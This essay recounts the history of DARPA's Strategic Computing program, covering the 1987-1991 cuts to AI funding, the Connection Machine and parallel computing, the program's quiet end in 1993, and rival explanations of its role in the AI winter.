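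John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, thought Schwartz had misunderstood the field. *Notes on Jack Schwartz's Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1987) answered a paper that Schwartz had written before he joined DARPA. As McCarthy understood it, Schwartz wanted researchers to extract precise mathematical problems from AI's confused goals and then solve them. McCarthy replied that too little of intelligence comes in that form, and he gave chess as an example. A chess program has to consider its own moves, the replies to them, and so on, so the number of positions multiplies at every step. Alpha-beta search lets the program abandon a line of play once it knows that one of the players would avoid it. If the program also tries the best moves first, it need examine only about the square root of the total, or 1,000 positions out of a million. According to McCarthy, the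 advances in computer chess were not conventional mathematical discoveries, and Donald Knuth's mathematical analysis of alpha-beta had missed the point by assuming that the program tried moves in random order.

McCarthy also disagreed with Schwartz about what was holding AI back. He understood Schwartz to blame the number of possibilities a program has to search, but McCarthy thought the main problem was that nobody knew how to write down the ordinary knowledge people use. Both men criticized MYCIN, a well-known medical expert system, which McCarthy had used to show that such programs lack common sense. He also thought robots would need "conceptual advances" before they could handle physical objects well. His objections are a good reason to pay for different AI research, but they don't support the 1983 timetable any more than Schwartz's views do.

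### What Schwartz cut and what he kept

ISTO's funding for AI and robotics, counting both Strategic Computing and its ordinary budget, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989. Schwartz cut the ordinary AI program from a planned $30.6 million to $21.8 million. He cut expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990. He also ended the land vehicle project and wound down the one on reconnaissance photographs.

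Schwartz chose to cut AI, and Fields pressed him to cut it further. The general squeeze on DARPA's budget did not force the cuts. DARPA's *Amended FY 1988/1989 Biennial Budget Justification of Estimates* (1988) cut the agency's request for early-stage research in fiscal 1989 by $98.7 million, to $526.3 million, which was still about 5 percent more than it had spent in 1987. AI researchers could not easily replace the lost money, because most federal support for AI came from DARPA and other parts of the Defense Department, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

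The researchers were angry. At Carnegie Mellon, Allen Newell and Raj Reddy gave Schwartz a half-hour briefing on three years of progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing. He told them he saw no improvement, and when they asked why, he said he "didn't see any new ideas". One researcher concluded that they would have got an F whatever they did. Pamela McCorduck later wrote that Schwartz had cut AI "deeply and brutally". Her co-author Feigenbaum, whose field was expert systems, thought Schwartz had treated him fairly.

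McCorduck's verdict is truer of expert systems than of AI as a whole. After that briefing, Schwartz raised the budgets for speech recognition and Navlab, two of the three subjects the Carnegie Mellon researchers had presented. Speech researchers were developing standard tests, so he could measure their progress. Kanade's reputation helped Navlab. Schwartz also started programs in neural networks, machine learning and benchmarks for AI methods. ALVINN, the neural network that steered Navlab, fits his tastes well, but crediting him with it would go too far.

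Inside DARPA, Robert Simpson and Allen Sears, the program managers for AI, tried to defend the field. In November 1987 they called Reddy, then president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, for help answering the director's office, which had asked what AI had achieved, how its progress could be measured and how much more money it would need. Simpson compiled a list of more than 80 AI systems that were in use or at the prototype stage, and said he could fund AI research for a decade for the price of one bomber. This did not persuade Schwartz, but Fields eventually restored much of the ordinary AI budget for 1991. In *DARPA Director Craig Fields* (2007), Fields called AI "a fabulous success without credit" because its methods had spread into ordinary software under other names, but he did not mention that he had pressed for the cuts.

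### Squires and the Connection Machine

Schwartz thought DARPA should back parallel computers. He had worked on them, so he was not a neutral judge, but Squires had results to show.

Squires took computer designs through stages. Researchers worked out a design on paper, built a small prototype and, if it did well, built a larger one. DARPA then bought early copies and placed them with researchers, who could find uses for them and write software. Squires preferred designs that could grow by adding more identical modules, and he liked to change only part of the machine at a time. In Intel's Touchstone series, the engineers improved how the first machine moved data in and out, gave the second a faster processor, and gave the third more processors and faster links between them. This let them see what each change contributed.

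The best-known product of this method was the Connection Machine, made by a new company called Thinking Machines. The full-size version had about 65,000 simple processors, each with its own small memory. A controlling computer sent out one instruction at a time, and all the processors carried it out at the same time, each on its own data. For example, the machine could find edges in a picture by having each processor compare one dot with its neighbors, so the whole picture took about as long as a single dot.

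DARPA had paid for the Connection Machine with AI in mind. By 1987 Squires had realized that it also suited calculations in physics, where each processor could handle a small volume of air or water. Thinking Machines introduced a second model that April, with double the processor clock speed, far more memory and improved arithmetic. By 1988 this model could sustain 2 to 10 billion calculations a second on large problems. DARPA placed at least 16 of them with other organizations over the next two and a half years, though the navy and the missile defense program paid for some.

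The Connection Machine helped AI less than Kahn had hoped. A program that reasons in steps often needs the result of one step before it can start the next, so most of the processors sit idle. Squires had also made the software problem worse when his budget shrank in 1986, because he cut funding for prototype machines by less than 4 percent and for everything else, including programming tools, by 86 percent. He covered part of the loss with money from the missile defense program, which gave him $209.2 million between 1987 and 1992.

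Even Schwartz could not find Squires much more money. DARPA's spending on developing new parallel machines stayed at around $20 million a year. In August 1988 Squires estimated that he needed $32 million for his whole program, and he had to look outside the agency for funding.

### Grand challenges replace machine intelligence

Scientists had wanted faster computers for years. In 1983 the United States had about 60 supercomputers, only three of them at universities. Officials at the Energy Department and the National Security Agency worried that Japan would take over the supercomputer market. Cooper did not share their concern, and told a Los Alamos conference that year that conventional supercomputers had little use outside the national laboratories and that DARPA would concentrate on AI.

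By 1987 DARPA staff were helping to write a national plan for such machines. In June Amarel presented the White House science office with a proposal he had prepared with Squires and William Scherlis, another ISTO program manager. They wanted to build parallel computers capable of a trillion operations a second during the 1990s. Others proposed a fast national research network. The science office combined the two proposals in a strategy for high-performance computing, with $1.74 billion of new money over five years for several agencies. Squires was executive secretary for the report. He and his colleagues adopted much of Strategic Computing's method, including buying prototypes for researchers, but left out AI.

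Squires also wrote a plan for DARPA. By the fall of 1988 he had worked out that the least risky way to reach a trillion operations a second was to connect 1,000 processors, each capable of a billion. He put the cost at more than $1.1 billion over seven years.

To justify such speeds, the planners collected "grand challenges", scientific and engineering problems too large for existing computers, such as forecasting weather and climate, designing drugs and semiconductors, and modeling nuclear fusion. Like the land vehicle in the 1983 plan, these were meant to create a demand for better computers. Roland and Shiman object that Squires had built the machines first and was now looking for problems to suit them. This seems right about Squires, who had started out building computers for AI, but there was real demand for faster computers, as there never was for the land vehicle. One Cray supercomputer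 in Pittsburgh served 1,700 researchers between 1986 and 1989, and the center reported a surge of proposals when it replaced the machine with a faster model.

In the spring of 1989 Squires also drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing, to run from 1990 to 1995. He kept the layered diagram of 1983 but moved machine intelligence from its own layer into "software". DARPA never released the plan.

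### Fields, Boehm and the quiet end

Fields became DARPA's director in May 1989 and saved Strategic Computing as a separate program, with Squires as its director, but he did not publicize it. He feared Congress would think DARPA was being paid twice for the same work, once through Strategic Computing and once through ISTO's ordinary budget. DARPA had already stopped publishing annual reports on the program, and Fields did not mention it by name at his budget hearings in March 1990.

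He also wanted products that the services could use. After the 1988 demonstration, DARPA had already moved the pilot's associate to an office for prototypes and ordered the Air Force to produce something ready for an existing aircraft. Lockheed's engineers turned to less risky technology, much as Martin's had done. DARPA called the final demonstration, in June 1992, an "unqualified success". Captain Carl Lizza, an Air Force scientist on the project, considered it a failure and said the cockpit displays were "anything but intelligent".

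Barry Boehm, a software engineer from the aerospace company TRW, took over ISTO in November 1989 and also became director of Strategic Computing. He had been skeptical of AI, but McCarthy, Feigenbaum and others visited and convinced him that the field might not survive without DARPA. With Fields's approval, he restored the money Schwartz had cut. He spent some of it on smaller, better-defined projects, such as extracting useful information from intercepted speech and written documents, and helping analysts study images. Roland and Shiman also count DART among these projects, although it came from the separate planning program.

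Fields lost his job in April 1990. DARPA had put $4 million into Gazelle Microcircuits, a small California chip company, in return for a share of its profits. Bush's advisers opposed government support for particular companies, and the White House wanted DARPA to fund only military technology, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hi-Tech Short-Circuit*. Fields had a broader view of defense. His successor, Reis, recalled in *DARPA Director Victor Reis* that Fields expected the next threat to be economic and to come from countries like Japan. The Pentagon told Fields to resign, move to another post or be fired. The dispute was about industrial policy and had little to do with AI, but when Fields left, DARPA lost the last director who had taken a close interest in Strategic Computing.

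In June 1991 Victor Reis split ISTO in two. Boehm headed the Software and Intelligent Systems Technology Office, which took over AI, and Squires headed the Computer Systems Technology Office, which took over the computers. Kahn, Cooper and Amarel, despite their many disagreements, had all wanted AI and the computers to develop together. Strategic Computing also disappeared from DARPA's telephone directory that year.

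Congress, meanwhile, was backing high-performance computing. Senator Al Gore had championed it since the late 1980s, and Bush signed the High-Performance Computing Act on 9 December 1991. The act provided no money, but the administration had asked for $638 million across the government for fiscal 1992, $149 million more than the year before. DARPA's share of the increase was $49 million. After Gore became vice president in 1993, the new administration shifted the emphasis from very fast machines toward networks.

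Squires stayed in his new office only until August 1993, when DARPA dismissed him. Rival manufacturers had complained that DARPA favored Thinking Machines and Intel, which together had about two-thirds of the market for computers with very large numbers of processors. That May, Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, had found that DARPA was not involved in any major purchase of any other company's machines. They also accused DARPA of "overemphasizing hardware" while the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful, which was a fair description of the choice Squires had made in 1986. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in August 1994.

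Strategic Computing's budget line ran out on 30 June 1993, after DARPA had spent $1,000,417,775.68 on the program. No one officially cancelled it, and DARPA never gave Congress a formal account of what had become of machine intelligence.

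## Rival explanations of why it ended, and its part in the AI winter

DARPA never explained why it gave up on machine intelligence, so the explanations come from outsiders. Some think the technology was not ready. Roland and Shiman blame the lack of any way to connect the program's parts, and other writers point to budget cuts and politics. Others argue that the program did not fail but found a better goal. The evidence that the technology was not ready is the strongest, although it doesn't explain why DARPA lost interest in AI when it did. Strategic Computing probably deepened the AI winter, the slump in AI funding and confidence from about 1987 to 1993, but it did not start it.

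### The doubters of 1984

In January 1983 DeLauer asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, to look for military uses for the new computers. The task force was not hostile. Cooper sponsored it, and its chairman, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, had helped create one of the first expert systems. Its report, *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984), called DARPA's use of three specific applications "absolutely right".

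They also warned that nobody knew exactly how to make a computer see well enough to drive, follow a pilot's ordinary speech or make sense of a changing battle. They expected the AI methods to hold the program back more than the hardware would. A typical laboratory demonstration used 100 rules and 10,000 items of data, and could take a day to answer. A life-or-death military system would need 10,000 rules and 10 million items, and would have to answer in a second. Until recently, each rule had cost about $1,000 to write. At that price, the rules alone for the 30,000-rule system DARPA wanted would have cost $30 million.

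Two members added their own letters. Robert Everett, president of the research organization MITRE, had worked on SAGE, an early computerized air defense system that ran fewer than 100,000 instructions a second. He doubted that a thousandfold increase in computing power would help much until people understood the military problems better. He wanted computers to take over routine staff work before anyone tried to replace experts. Tanks then had a crew of four, and Everett asked how anyone could build one with no crew when they could not yet build one with a crew of two.

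Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's System/360 computers, agreed with Everett. He endorsed the task force's report and liked the idea of letting applications drive research, but he thought DARPA had made AI sound much further along than it was. The task force had found only two or three expert systems in operational use. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ready to be solved. He supported the pilot's associate, provided DARPA put a modest version into real aircraft early. He saw no believable way to get from existing vision software to the land vehicle, and he thought a commander's mind should be the last thing to automate.

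Brooks was right about the land vehicle. Battle management became the most successful of the three applications, which seems to contradict him, but its FRESH system mostly did the kind of staff work that he and Everett had recommended starting with. DARPA never tried his plan for the pilot's associate.

### Killer robots and missile defense

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) objected on different grounds. The group grew out of an electronic discussion about nuclear war that began at Xerox's Palo Alto research center in 1981. Its members asked who would write an armed robot's rules for opening fire, and how it would recognize friendly troops or children. They also thought AI was too unreliable to trust with weapons. In 1984, CPSR member Severo Ornstein and his co-authors attributed the plan to "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and a habit of exaggerating in proposals.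 Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, considers their description apt.

DARPA did little to win the critics over. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a summary of his articles from 1985 to 1987, Jacky calls the Defense Department's responses "blustering". Roland and Shiman think CPSR's opposition raised the program's standing in the Pentagon.

Some critics also suspected that Strategic Computing was hiding part of the cost of the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. They had some reason to, since the two programs had similar names and appeared in the same year, and DARPA was already researching missile defense. The Defense Science Board also listed missile defense among the most valuable uses for the new computers. *ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, claims that DARPA chose the name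 to benefit from Reagan's plan, but gives no source.

The evidence against a hidden link between Strategic Computing and missile defense is stronger than the evidence for one. Kahn finished his first draft in September 1982, six months before Reagan announced the missile plan. Most of the applications were for conventional fighting, which the task force pointed out because the word "strategic" suggested otherwise. Cooper and DeLauer both doubted that missile defense would work and feared that it would take money from better projects, so they helped move its research into a separate office. Jacky, who opposed both programs, treats them as separate, and Roland and Shiman found no sign of a hidden link. The missile defense program later paid for some of Squires's parallel computers, but that money went into Strategic Computing, not out of it.

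### A warning of winter

AI researchers were also worried. At the field's national conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described what might happen within five years if everything went wrong, though he did not think it was likely. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records that he imagined Strategic Computing collapsing "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll". Japan would abandon the Fifth Generation, the new AI companies would fail and the large ones would lose interest. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects, because nobody would pay for anything called AI. McDermott said that some people already called this the "AI Winter".

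Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried because large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint their employers, whose presidents would then complain to the Secretary of Defense. He also said a DARPA official had told him that the agency had more money than researchers to spend it on.

Ohlander, DARPA's program manager for AI, replied that the officials in charge were "pretty level-headed" and did not expect anything beyond the state of the art. He also thought that government funding was hard to start but tended to continue once started. This was an odd defense of a program that had promised a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle. Ohlander left DARPA the following year. DARPA canceled the vehicle within McDermott's five years, although AI never lost its funding as completely as McDermott had imagined.

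### Was the technology ready?

Salisbury argues that DARPA oversold AI and then ran into budget cuts and slow progress. *ARPA and SCI* attributes the program's end almost entirely to the technology. Computers eventually became far faster than the 1983 planners had asked for, but the expert systems running on them did not become generally intelligent. Faster computers let a program apply its rules more quickly, but people still had to write the rules. MYCIN, the medical expert system, had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would have taken more than 1,200 person-years. In 1992 Hayes-Roth, whose company had tried to build DARPA's general tool, wrote that there was still no theory for making such systems much larger while keeping their behavior understandable.

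This argument fits expert systems and vision very well but fits speech recognition badly, because speech researchers met their targets. In 1983 the planners thought expert systems and vision were the most promising parts of AI, so they did not know which parts were ready. That supports Kahn's case for backing several lines of research at once.

The argument also doesn't explain the timing. Expert systems had much the same weaknesses in 1985 as in 1988, but by 1988 Schwartz was in charge and willing to act on them. Fields and Boehm later restored the money for AI, though expert systems had seen no breakthrough.

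### Could anyone have joined the parts?

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program "failed for want of connection". DARPA could develop chips, computers and software separately, but had no reliable way to combine them in one working system. Many of its schedules depended on technology that did not exist yet. In 1984, for example, DARPA's planners recommended running battle management simulations on the Butterfly, a parallel computer that was not due to be evaluated until 1986. Even the successes often relied on technology from outside the program, such as the laptop that Carnegie Mellon's third Navlab used on the road, which Strategic Computing had not paid for.

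The dispute between Kahn and Cooper and later changes of plan made this worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a way of managing the program. They think Squires's step-by-step method worked best, but it worked partly because he gave up the original goal.

The last pages of Roland and Shiman's book weaken the case against the managers. They compare the program with Apollo, whose engineers already had most of the parts they needed or could see how to make them. Strategic Computing's researchers still had to invent theirs, and Roland and Shiman write that no plan could have connected such parts in advance. If they are right, the main problem was the state of the technology, and better management would not have saved the program. *ARPA and SCI* makes this objection more bluntly and complains that the book spends too much time on managers.

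That goes too far the other way. Giving Martin Marietta the right operating system and a network connection in 1985 would have required no new invention, and university software would have reached the land vehicle sooner. But a better-run project would still have lacked a vision program that worked in all weather and on all roads.

### Cuts, politics and turnover

The case for blaming money and politics starts in 1985, when the three founders left within about six months. Strategic Computing had no office or head of its own from February 1985 until June 1986, and the big budget cuts came in the middle of this period. Amarel then spent much of his time trying to get the money back, so nobody found out whether his plan for joining the parts would have worked. Between September 1985 and November 1989, the main computer office had three permanent directors, each with a different idea of what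 AI research should be.

Politics also affected what DARPA bought. In *Computer technology*, his 2003 review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic notes that the Pentagon had given another program a near-monopoly on silicon chip research. Most observers thought this was why DARPA put its own chip money into gallium arsenide, a faster but more difficult material. Chips took almost 30 percent of Strategic Computing's spending in 1984, mostly for gallium arsenide production lines, while AI got 13 percent.

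Still, DARPA spent $1 billion over the ten years. The 1986 cuts hit parallel computers harder than AI, yet only parallel computing survived. Schwartz chose to make the later cuts to AI. Lack of money and steady leadership explains why work came late and why promising projects had no time to recover, but not why DARPA preferred parallel computing to AI.

### Did it fail, or change its goal?

Alic thinks it would be "misleading" to call Strategic Computing a failure. He says that its goals had to change as researchers learned what was possible, and that a new military system can take 15 or 20 years to reach the forces. *ARPA and SCI* counts parallel computing as a big success because the program's researchers showed that people could build, program and sell machines with thousands of processors. It also praises MOSIS, a chip-making service that Kahn had funded before Strategic Computing began.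 MOSIS delivered chips within two months for a few hundred dollars and handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year.

These achievements are real, and they fit Kahn's idea of the program better than Cooper's. But Kahn wanted the faster computers for AI, and if a program can replace its goal after missing it, it can never fail. Even the success in parallel computing depended heavily on the government. According to Alic, 90 percent of Thinking Machines' computers went to federal agencies or defense contractors.

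### Did it cause the AI winter?

*ARPA and SCI* states that the end of Strategic Computing "partially caused" the AI winter. The dates make this doubtful for the companies that sold Lisp machines, expensive computers built specially to run LISP. Their market collapsed in 1987, and Schwartz took over ISTO only in November of that year, so his cuts cannot have caused the collapse. The National Research Council blames general-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, which were improving quickly and left customers little reason to buy a special machine.

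Expert systems were also disappointing many of the businesses that bought them. Some companies reported large savings and kept using theirs, but others found them too narrow, and a small change in working practice could make a system useless until somebody rewrote its rules. DARPA's contractors were running into much the same faults, so the companies and Strategic Computing suffered from a common cause.

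DARPA did help to create the boom. The National Research Council credits Strategic Computing with attracting a great deal of industrial investment and venture capital to AI, and says the Lisp-machine business was clearly tied to the program. Part of what collapsed in 1987 was therefore a market that DARPA had encouraged. University researchers also depended on the agency, as the Council's funding tables indicate:

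| Federal AI research ($ million) | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, with Strategic Computing | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA, with Strategic Computing | 78 | 112 | 179 | 180 | 187 |
| All agencies, without it | 57 | 94 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| DARPA, without it | 29 | 49 | 63 | 88 | 72 |

The tables put DARPA's share of the AI funding over these five years at about 70 percent. That is too high, because they appear to count all of Strategic Computing as AI, including its chips and computers. For 1984 they add $49 million, the program's whole budget that year. Without Strategic Computing, DARPA's share was about 49 percent. The true share must lie between the two, and even 49 percent was large enough for DARPA to hurt the field by cutting back.

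DARPA's funding for basic AI research began to fall in 1988, from $44 million to $36 million. Agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million, which made up the difference nationally, though not necessarily for the same laboratories. The tables end that year, before the worst of Schwartz's cuts. They suggest that the AI winter reached the companies first and the DARPA-funded laboratories a year or two later.

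### The comparison with AI today

Salisbury told the story in 2020 as a warning to the Defense Department not to promise too much for AI again. That warning still applies, and Martin Marietta's crowded schedule of demonstrations illustrates the danger. The task force's warning about the gap between a demonstration and a reliable system also still applies.

The technical comparison is much weaker. Salisbury observed that more computing power had not produced general AI in the 1980s, which was true of programs built from hand-written rules. Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of data, and have improved greatly as their developers have given them more computing power. Kahn's hope that faster machines would make AI work was wrong about expert systems but much closer to right about neural networks.
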